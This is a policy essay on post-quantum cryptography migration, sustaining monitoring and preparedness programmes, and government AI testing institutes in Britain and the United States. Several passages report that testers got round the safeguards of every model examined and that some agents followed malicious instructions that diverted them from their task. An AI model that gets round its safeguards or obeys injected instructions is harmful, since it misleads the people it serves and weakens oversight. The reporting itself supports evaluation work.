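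A paper dated 23 November describes using AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on RSA, an older encryption method, more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. If a smaller quantum computer can break RSA, *z* is shorter than planners had assumed.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. The main result is a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, for some problems in the family behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. As these problems get larger, the computation the algorithm needs grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. At the sizes in use, however, it needs far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical.

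The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, had seen the work in advance. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the weakest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured block of the lattice, but the standards become stronger by adding more blocks of a fixed size, so the result does not apply to them directly. One panel member works for IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, but the margin is so large that any bias would hardly matter. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether it will ever become practical.

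On 2 December the NSA and two other US federal bodies issued a different warning, stating that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Neither document named the discoveries. The NSA told operators to remove several widely used methods that it had never approved for these systems, but did not say that anybody had broken them. It left the lattice standards in place.

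The next day Whitehouse told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice research. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the attack.

Also on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It asked organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration, starting with critical and high-risk systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, NIST will also publish a faster schedule for retiring the old methods, but it gave no new dates.

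The secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside government to judge how much less time they have. The warning's remedy is clear, but a hospital or a small country cannot check whether the danger affects its own systems. Informed organisations also drew different conclusions about dates. Cloudflare's chief executive cited "new information" when he moved the company's deadline from 2029 to 2027. The NCSC, which learned of the discovery through classified channels, kept its timetable but said its deadlines "aren't optional". It wants organisations to find their vulnerable systems and make a plan by 2028, move the most important ones by 2031 and finish by 2035.

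### Starting early or waiting

Starting early can be a mistake. An agency that had built its systems around HAWK in the spring of 2026 would have been looking for a replacement by August. NIST's long competition spared organisations that expense by giving attackers time to find weaknesses before anyone depended on the designs. Waiting provides useful information while researchers are still testing the candidates.

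Haste also causes faults. After the lattice results, Ryan advised organisations already using the new standards to change nothing for now, because they were more likely to lose secrets through a mistake in a rushed change than through the attack. Money and skilled staff are limited, and most organisations face ordinary break-ins every week. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, called for speed but also advised most users to improve their general cyber resilience and take a measured approach to the migration.

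But anyone who waits keeps the old encryption, which is weaker against a quantum computer than the new. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California San Diego, explains in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break RSA than to run the new attack on lattices. An organisation that installs the wrong algorithm may have to pay for a second migration, but if it waits too long, no later spending can make the copied data secret again.

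The case for starting now is strong for data that must stay secret for a decade, because NIST has published standards and migration will still take years. A town has little reason to start now on its swimming-pool bookings and can reasonably wait for its supplier's next update. An organisation between these cases can begin by listing where it uses encryption, which data must stay secret longest and which suppliers must act first. It will need this list whichever algorithm it adopts, and making it requires very little commitment and shortens the migration that follows.

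### Designs that allow later replacement

Engineers can limit the harm from a wrong choice by making encryption easy to replace, a property known as crypto-agility. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes this as the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the systems that rely on them. In many organisations, each application and device has its own built-in encryption, so engineers must update them one by one. In an agile system, applications use a shared component, and engineers change the algorithm there.

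Agility reduces *y* in Mosca's inequality for the next migration. Suppose the foreign ministry has finished migrating when researchers announce that somebody will be able to break the new encryption in 10 years. If another migration takes 8 years, the ministry faces 8 years of exposure. If it can change the algorithm in one year, the exposure falls to one year.

Agility cannot protect cables once an adversary has copied them. The ministry therefore needs a hybrid, which combines two methods so that an attacker has to break both. NIST compares it to two padlocks on one door. If each method had a 5 per cent chance of failing while the data must stay secret, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 per cent.

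It is difficult to make the methods in a hybrid independent of each other. Many current hybrids pair ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method, which guards against an ordinary computer breaking ML-KEM. But a quantum computer that could break ML-KEM would almost certainly break the elliptic-curve method too. CIRG therefore encourages hybrids with different mathematical foundations and wants NIST to standardise more kinds of algorithm. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which does not rely on lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. Hybrids need more computing power, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*. The extra demand matters little for a data centre but can be a problem for a small sensor.

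Buyers have to ask for equipment with replaceable algorithms when they buy it, because some devices check their own software with a signature method that is fixed in the hardware and cannot be changed later. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants new equipment to have spare memory and processing power for algorithms that do not exist yet. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). An army that buys a radio without such algorithms in 2026 and plans to keep it for 15 years will be using it until 2041 unless the army pays to replace the radio early.

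## Paying for capabilities and keeping them in working order

The purchase price of the army's radio is only part of what it will cost by 2041. The army also has to pay for people to operate and repair it, update its software and practise with it, and will eventually have to replace it. A finance ministry can easily cut these later payments, because a radio that nobody knows how to operate looks much the same in storage as one that is ready for use.

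### The costs that follow a purchase

The later payments can be large, as they are for the worldwide network that monitors for nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, has been building the network since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all such explosions. The stations measure ground tremors and low-frequency sound in the sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the planned 321 stations were installed and certified by the end of 2025.

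Although most of the network is complete, the CTBTO's budget for 2025 was about $139 million. It employed 325 people, two thirds of them on work related to verification. It maintained or gave technical support to more than 130 stations and handled 381 shipments of equipment and supplies. Engineers worked on 62 projects to replace old or failing equipment and finished 13 of them. The organisation also trained station operators and prepared a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026, its first on that scale since 2014.

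Lassina Zerbo, a former head of the CTBTO, told Inter Press Service that countries had invested about $1 billion in creating the network, so one year's budget is about 14 per cent of the cost of building it. The budget also covers data analysis and running the organisation, so upkeep alone costs less, but a government that budgeted only for construction would soon have run out of money.

### How capability decays

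Economists use a simple equation for anything that wears out:

*capability this year = capability last year × (1 − rate of decay) + investment this year*

Suppose a government has 100 units of money to spend over five years. Each unit buys one unit of capability, and a fifth of the capability decays every year. The government can spend everything in the first year or 20 units a year.

| Year | All 100 units spent in year 1 | 20 units spent each year |
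|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 36 |
| 3 | 64 | 49 |
| 4 | 51 | 59 |
| 5 | 41 | 67 |

Spending all the money at once gives more capability in each of the first three years, so it suits a danger that is close, such as an expected wave of drone attacks next summer. Spreading the money evenly gives more from the fourth year and suits a danger whose timing is unknown. To maintain 100 units from the start, the government would need to add 20 units in each later year, for a total of 180 over the five years.

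The equation ignores lead time by assuming that money becomes capability in the year it is spent. It also treats decay as smooth, but machines that a government buys together tend to fail together. *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment* (Perez Campos and Grobbelaar, 2025), on the test ban network, lists simultaneous failures among stations of similar age as one of the main risks. Half a capability may also be worth much less than half the value of a complete one, because a laboratory with every instrument but no qualified analyst cannot identify anything.

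Capabilities also decay faster when attackers change their methods, so funding for emerging threats has to cover new techniques and retraining as well as spare parts.

### Crisis spending and neglect

Governments often spend heavily after a scare and then let the capability decay. *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* (Kadlec, 2013) describes this pattern in American defences against biological and chemical weapons. Medical research slowed after President Nixon ended the country's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Nixon moved most of the defensive work to the civilian health department, which never received the necessary money or mandate. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the American armed forces had only limited stocks of vaccines and drugs against biological weapons, and industry could not supply everything they needed.

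The Pentagon increased its efforts after that war, but civilian preparations lagged until the anthrax letters of 2001. Congress then raised the National Institutes of Health's annual funding for work on such threats to $1.6 billion.

Spending on pandemic preparedness has been falling. The World Health Organization (WHO) ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023. It has since cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and still had to find another $1.7 billion, according to Expansión's *¿Pandemia por H2N3 K?* (2025). Foreign aid for health was 30 to 40 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2023. In March 2025 the WHO surveyed 108 low- and middle-income countries, and in some of them the cuts had reduced services such as disease surveillance and emergency preparedness by up to 70 per cent. More than 50 countries reported job losses among health and care workers.

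Funding has fallen partly because memories of the pandemic are fading and partly because the United States deliberately changed its policy. The Trump administration refused to pay the WHO its dues for 2024 and 2025 and froze nearly all American foreign aid. Whatever the reason, when a laboratory in a poorer country loses its funding, its technicians find other work and the next donor has to train new ones.

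Stopping payments and restarting them later can appear to save money. Suppose a government that has 100 units of capability stops paying for five years. It saves 100 units of money and still has 33 units of capability, so it can spend 67 to return to full strength and keep the other 33. If emergency prices are 50 per cent higher, rebuilding costs 101 and the saving disappears. The danger in the meantime is more serious than the expense, because the country is below full strength for five years and for as long as the rebuilding takes. A government that can rebuild in a month may reasonably take that risk, but one that needs three years is relying on no attack coming before it finishes.

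### Compulsory dues and the test ban network

Governments have tried several ways to keep money coming in quiet years. International organisations often rely on assessed contributions, in which each member owes a set share of the budget. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* explains that countries accept a legal obligation to pay these dues when they join a UN body, and that the dues provide regular income for staff and core work. The CTBTO, which is separate from the UN, also depends on assessed contributions.

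Regular income has mattered for the test ban network because the work has taken far longer than planned. Its founders expected to prepare the system in three years, according to EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*. Thirty years later, nine of the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force still have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports. The members have paid for the network even though the treaty is not in force.

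The International Monitoring System has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*). According to Pérez Campos (2025), in *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*, 22 stations detected the first test in 2006, when 53 per cent of the network was installed, and analysts could place it within an area of 880 square kilometres. By the sixth test in 2017, 90 per cent of the network was installed. That test was detected by 134 stations, and analysts could place it within 109 square kilometres.

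The estimates also improved because the later explosions were generally larger and easier to locate. The January 2016 test was slightly weaker than the one before it, and the area grew from 181 to 193 square kilometres even though the network had gained 15 stations. Even the 2006 estimate was within the 1,000 square kilometres that the treaty would allow inspectors to search.

Those inspectors cannot inspect any site until the treaty is in force, and the network may not detect very small explosions. The United States alleges that China carried out such a test in June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the available data are inconclusive.

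Much of the equipment is now old. Pérez Campos, who directs the network, counted 273 certified stations but only 60 that had been recertified after a change to one of their main systems. If a station's equipment lasts 15 years on average, engineers need to renew about 20 stations a year, but they finished 13 projects in 2025. Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar describe a "critical funding gap" and warn that spare parts are running low. They also list the risk that quantum computers will undermine the security of the network's data, a cost nobody could have budgeted for in 1996.

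The members nevertheless froze the 2026 budget at the previous year's figure, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. They let the organisation keep $12.4 million of an earlier surplus and put $9.9 million of that towards sustaining the network, but this is one-off money. The European Union raised its concern about the freeze at a meeting in August 2026 and urged countries in arrears to pay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

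The treaty makes each host country pay the running costs of its own auxiliary seismic stations, which supplement the main ones. Some developing countries have struggled to do so, and the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have been helping to keep their stations going. Two Indonesian stations and one in Kazakhstan resumed operations in 2025. The main stations have also had problems despite their shared funding, and most of the CTBTO's 18 urgent purchases that year were for main stations that had stopped working properly or were about to.

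Funding through dues also depends on countries paying them. The CTBTO had collected about 84 per cent of its 2025 dues by the end of that year, down from about 95 per cent a year earlier. At the end of September 2025, United Nations members still owed $1.87 billion of the $3.5 billion due for that year, and the United States owed $1.5 billion of that, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions* (2025). The usual penalty, losing the vote in the General Assembly, applies only when a country owes at least two years' dues.

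The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has had to interrupt its work for this reason. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, mainly because of unpaid American dues, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). It had also used up a reserve of €8 million, and its director-general announced a pause in operations for December. The pause includes deployments to Syria, where inspectors had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons. It also affects activities that donors partly fund through separate grants.

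### Money set aside in advance

A government that wants a company to build something may have to promise the money years ahead. American drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for anthrax or smallpox attacks, because the government was the only likely customer and might lose interest. Developing a new vaccine or drug can take more than ten years and cost over $1 billion. Under Project BioShield, which became law in 2004, the United States set aside $5.593 billion for purchases over ten years.

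The Department of Homeland Security first had to decide that a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent was a material threat to national security. The health department could promise to buy a fixed quantity of a treatment at a fixed price, up to eight years before it expected regulators to license the product. It paid mostly on delivery and could cancel without paying if the company missed its targets.

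The first contract, worth $877.5 million, went to VaxGen, a small Californian company that had never brought a vaccine through licensing. VaxGen was to supply 75 million doses of an anthrax vaccine, 25 million of them within two years. Congress's auditors later judged that this timetable would have been unrealistic even for a larger manufacturer. The health department cancelled the contract in December 2006. Because the contract tied payment to delivery, the department had paid VaxGen only $1.5 million, but the country had lost two years and still had no new vaccine.

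The promise of a sale gave VaxGen a customer, but the company still had to finance expensive trials and solve the manufacturing problems itself. In 2006 Congress created an agency, BARDA, to support companies through late-stage development. By January 2013 BioShield had awarded 11 contracts worth $2.686 billion and bought eight products, five of which had licences. They covered four of the 15 agents that the government had named as material threats. Kadlec, who argued for renewing the programme, considered this a good return. Nobody has had to use the stockpile in a mass attack, so it is hard to estimate how many lives it would save.

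The money was also less secure than companies had hoped. By 2011 Congress had removed $1.461 billion, more than a quarter of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. Some of it went to related work, including preparations for pandemic influenza, so preparedness as a whole lost less than that. The health department eventually committed about $3.309 billion to purchases, 59 per cent of the original sum, according to *The Project BioShield Act*, also by the Congressional Research Service.

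When the ten years ended, Congress authorised $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018, according to ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office. The yearly average was almost unchanged, but an authorisation only permits spending. Congress still had to approve the money itself, so companies no longer had the guarantee that the programme was created to give them.

### A long national programme

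The Nunn-Lugar programme lasted for decades without such a guarantee. In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Congress then renewed the programme year after year, usually with $300 million to $500 million, and provided about $8 billion in total over two decades.

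American contractors and their local partners cut up missiles, bombers and submarines and improved security at storage sites. The programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic nuclear warheads and destroy over 900 intercontinental missiles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. The programme deserves only part of the credit, because Russia would have scrapped some of its weapons anyway under arms control treaties, and diplomacy did much to persuade the other three countries. But it paid for work that governments with collapsing economies could hardly afford.

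Support from both parties made the yearly votes fairly dependable, but in 2002 new projects stopped for months because the Bush administration would not certify that Russia was meeting conditions set by Congress. The programme also depended on Russian consent. Russia declined to extend the main agreement when it expired in 2013, and most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security ended the following year.

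Steady funding did not prevent waste either. The Pentagon spent almost $100 million on a plant at Krasnoyarsk to dispose of liquid rocket fuel, and then learned that Russia had already used the fuel for commercial space launches. A binding commitment to supply the fuel, or regular checks that it was still there, would have cost much less.

### Voluntary grants

UNIDIR has operated since 1980 and relies almost entirely on voluntary grants. It received $12.7 million in 2025, down from $14.3 million in 2024, although it had 44 donors, the second-highest number in its history. The European Union and Germany together gave more than a third of the voluntary contributions, while Cameroon gave $620. UNIDIR spent $13.6 million and covered the difference with money left over from earlier years.

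Of this money, donors tied 44 per cent of their 2025 funding tightly to particular uses and 49 per cent more loosely to programmes. The remaining 7 per cent, about $910,000, could be spent on anything and would cover about 24 days of spending. If a new danger appears during the year, the director has little money to move to it without finding another donor. The United Nations also provides about $786,000 a year from its regular budget, mainly for the salaries of the director and one other senior official. UNIDIR is trying to avoid a 20 per cent cut to this contribution.

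The institute still issued 132 publications and held 175 events in 2025. That is a substantial output for its budget, although the numbers don't measure whether any country is better prepared. To save money, it froze new posts, shortened contracts for vacant ones and limited travel. Most of its researchers work as contractors, and it has budgeted no pay rise for them in 2026, which it admits makes it harder to keep the best people. On cautious assumptions about income, it expects a deficit of $4.2 million in 2027.

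Grants work well for trying something new, such as the three-year scanning project that the European Union supports, but they are a poor way to pay for skills that an institution will need indefinitely. The same problem can arise with funds for poorer countries or an AI security institute on a short-term budget.

### Reviewing and closing programmes

A protected budget can also preserve a programme that no longer matters. In *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, DiNanno objected that the "interim" organisation had lasted nearly three decades while rival nuclear arsenals had grown. The United States was paying it $29 million a year when he wrote, and he wanted further funding to depend on goals and clear metrics. He also complained that China had blocked data from its stations and that a Russian station had shut down after a failed missile test in 2019.

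His complaint about missing data is serious, because a country could hide evidence by switching off its own stations. The growth of arsenals is a weaker argument against the network, which is meant to detect explosions. The CTBTO already measures some of its own performance, and in 2025 its communications links were available 96.6 per cent of the time, against a target of 99.5 per cent. It reports 99.6 per cent if it leaves out sites with long power cuts or maintenance work, but a power cut also stops the data, so the lower figure is more useful to anyone who relies on the network.

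A reviewer in 2005 could have made a good case for closing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network. No country was known to have tested a nuclear weapon since India and Pakistan in 1998, the US Senate had rejected the treaty, and the network was unfinished. North Korea carried out its first test the following year. A quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a capability is unnecessary, though governments will sometimes have to act on such evidence if they are to close capabilities they no longer need.

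BioShield's ten-year limit was useful because it forced Congress to decide in 2013 whether to continue the programme. A fixed end date works best if the review comes early enough for staff and suppliers to know the result before their contracts run out. The reviewers should not depend on the programme for their jobs, and they need to ask whether the danger still exists, whether the capability works in tests and whether something cheaper would do. They should also have the power to stop a project halfway, which might have saved much of the money spent at Krasnoyarsk.

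They also need to know how long it would take to rebuild what they close. If rebuilding would take a few weeks, the government can close the programme and restart it if the closure was a mistake. If it would take several years, the government can shrink the programme instead and keep a core of experienced staff who could train others. In the earlier example, keeping 100 units of capability costs 20 units of money a year, while keeping 25 costs five.

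## Building technical knowledge inside public institutions

Skilled people are usually the slowest part of a capability to replace, but they help a government little unless they work where officials can draw on their knowledge. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, recalls that Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. That was far too few, but the state finally had staff whose job was to inspect the mills in person.

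### What a ministry needs to judge a claim

Suppose an AI developer tells a ministry, in a long report, that its new model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. To check this claim rather than take the developer's word for it, the ministry needs a chemist and an AI engineer who can tell which tests are missing. They need computers, and perhaps a laboratory, to run those tests. They also need access to the model, preferably before its release and without its safeguards, so that they can also measure capabilities the safeguards would block. Finally, they need a senior official who will hear the result in time to act on it.

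Public institutions also have to keep the specialists they hire. Suppose an institute has 100 specialist posts, each newcomer needs six months to learn the work, and each post stays empty for four months after somebody leaves. If people stay for two years, a post provides 18 months of useful work in every 28, so the institute has the equivalent of about 64 experienced specialists. If they stay for four years, it has about 81, and its salary bill is only 8 per cent larger.

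Governments have found it easier to set up offices than to acquire technical skills. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used 22 indicators and public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to manage the most advanced AI. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation and on checking whether developers comply. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study excludes military AI and does not cover skills that governments keep secret, so some countries may be better prepared than they appear.

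### The chemical and biological weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW has roughly 500 staff, including inspectors who visit military sites and chemical plants. The treaty also requires a Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 independent experts advise the director-general on new developments. In May 2023 the OPCW opened the Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which gave it a modern laboratory and training space. More than 50 countries, the European Union and a few other donors covered the centre's cost of about €34 million through voluntary contributions.

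The OPCW also relies on a network of national laboratories, which must keep passing proficiency tests on samples containing unknown chemicals. Members needed this network in 2018, after somebody poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent. The OPCW sent its own team to collect samples, and laboratories in the network confirmed the British finding. In November 2019, the members added Novichok agents to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals.

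The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors or laboratories. A support unit of about four people in Geneva organises meetings, collects members' reports on their own activities and helps states apply the treaty. The convention has also lacked a scientific advisory body for decades. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, but the group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

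Discussion of scientific advice for the Biological Weapons Convention continued in late 2026. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes meetings that UNIDIR convened on scientific advice and on practical tools for the treaty. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) calls keeping pace with biology a "defining test" for the convention. In November, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argued that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and military equipment as well as those that AI makes possible.

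The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a technical body mattered in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine, which Washington denied. The members held a special meeting and heard both sides, but the convention had no inspectors to send to the laboratories in question, and the members failed to agree on a conclusion.

More staff would solve only part of this problem. A scientific board could tell members how AI affects pathogen design without any right to inspect, but even 500 staff could not carry out routine inspections, because the treaty gives nobody the right to do so. States spent years negotiating such a right until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. The support unit is small partly because members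 never agreed to give it more to do.

Biology is also harder to inspect than chemistry. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to use it on a large scale, but a few vials of bacteria can grow into a large quantity in equipment that also makes vaccines. As the United Nations notes, scientists can now run experiments remotely in cloud laboratories, so whoever designs a harmful experiment may never enter the building where it takes place.

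The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has plenty of technical expertise, but this has not been enough to ensure that violators are punished. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons after that date. The investigators could name those responsible, but punishing them was up to other states, which disagreed among themselves.

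### The UK AI Security Institute

Like the OPCW, national AI institutes have scientists and equipment, but they have hardly any more legal power than the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit. Britain established its institute, AISI, in November 2023. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It has more than 100 technical staff, and its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

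The science ministry, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, equal to two years of the planned budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute may need the extra money because a flat budget buys less each year and AI companies keep bidding up salaries.

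The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of testing. The reference article *AI Security Institute* quotes its finding that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. The testers also found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time an expert needed to do this rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

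Other tests measure how long a cyber task AI can complete unaided. The institute had found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The length grows about 2.8 times in a year if it doubles every eight months and about 5.3 times if it doubles every five, so an official who planned with the older figure would have expected only about half the actual growth.

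The results of AI cyber tests depend on how much computing the testers use. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's advice that officials should always ask how much computing a test used. An AI agent with more computing can make more attempts to break into a network, so a test that uses little may record a failure where an attacker with more would succeed.

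### How the British findings reached policy

The UK's AI Security Institute has several routes to decision-makers. One of its staff helped develop training on advanced AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

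In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, the day the institute published it, and argued for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It is unclear whether the letter changed his policy or supported one he had already chosen.

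The institute's findings have less influence over companies. The institute tested two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their release in 2026. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate that June in which one member said the testers had found ways round the safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The member added that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release regardless. The minister confirmed the tests but did not address that point. The government had used what it learned to advise British companies and regulators on their defences.

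By the time of the debate, the US government had used its export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models. Another member said the reason was security flaws. Britain had examined the models early but had no power to delay their release, whereas the US government could have them withdrawn at very short notice. The case does not prove that Anthropic should have held them back. If testers can get round every model's safeguards with enough effort, a rule against releasing any model with a known weakness would stop all releases, so somebody has to decide how much weakness is acceptable.

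Developers currently deal with Britain's AI Security Institute voluntarily, and the institute has no statutory power, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights notes in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards. That committee wants ministers to set the limits, the institute to supply the evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Separating testing from enforcement could help the institute, because a company's engineers may speak more openly to a scientist who cannot fine it.

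MPs have had trouble obtaining evidence themselves. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), the committee's chair, Byrne, complained that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute did appear on 13 October, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

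### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

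Other figures are slightly higher. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) gives $11 million and proposes $28 million for 2027, although funding for NIST's laboratory programmes would fall overall from $844 million to $729 million. IFP, an American think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. An AI search like the one that broke HAWK would use 1 per cent of a $10 million budget, and the centre has to cover many models and several kinds of danger.

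CAISI has good access to AI models despite its small budget. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their agreements, so all the major American developers take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can join tests in classified settings. The agreements are voluntary, and Congress has not given the centre a permanent legal basis.

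Its published work has been useful to buyers of AI. In September 2025, for example, it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. A government department can use this finding when choosing a model.

Then the centre stopped publishing. In Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, a US senator asked two White House officials about reports that the centre had received an order to stop publishing. The NIST website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt either began after that date or did not cover every foreign model. Officials with the right clearance may still read the centre's findings, but hospitals and state governments cannot use them and outside scientists cannot check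 them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) describes similar secrecy around the voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which the White House finalised in August and had not released by September.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, took the job in April and lost it after four days. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares, but White House officials were reportedly still concerned about his links to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was also acting director of the centre. An acting director with another full-time job can keep tests running but is badly placed to secure funding or recruit specialists.

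That month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which effect is stronger if the centre doesn't publish.

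### Staff, access and independence

Governments can employ specialists or hire them as contractors. If a specialist costs £180,000 a year to employ and an equally skilled contractor charges £1,500 a day, employment is cheaper once the government needs more than 120 days' work a year. Contracts therefore suit skills that are seldom needed, such as taking apart a particular kind of satellite receiver. But in an emergency the contractor may be busy with other clients, possibly including the company whose product has failed. The permanent staff must also include someone who can judge the quality of the contractor's work.

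A government can arrange voluntary access in weeks, and a developer that trusts the testers may hand over an unprotected model or explain a strange result that no law would require it to discuss. The British minister said the institute got early access because developers respect it. However, the developer decides what to share and for how long, and is most likely to hold back when the results could cost it money.

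Compulsory access would remove that choice, but developers might then cooperate only as much as the law requires. A country with a small market also risks losing the product, since most leading developers are foreign companies that could launch elsewhere. As a compromise, a government could require access to models above a certain level of capability and leave deeper collaboration voluntary. It could require access without also taking the power to stop a release.

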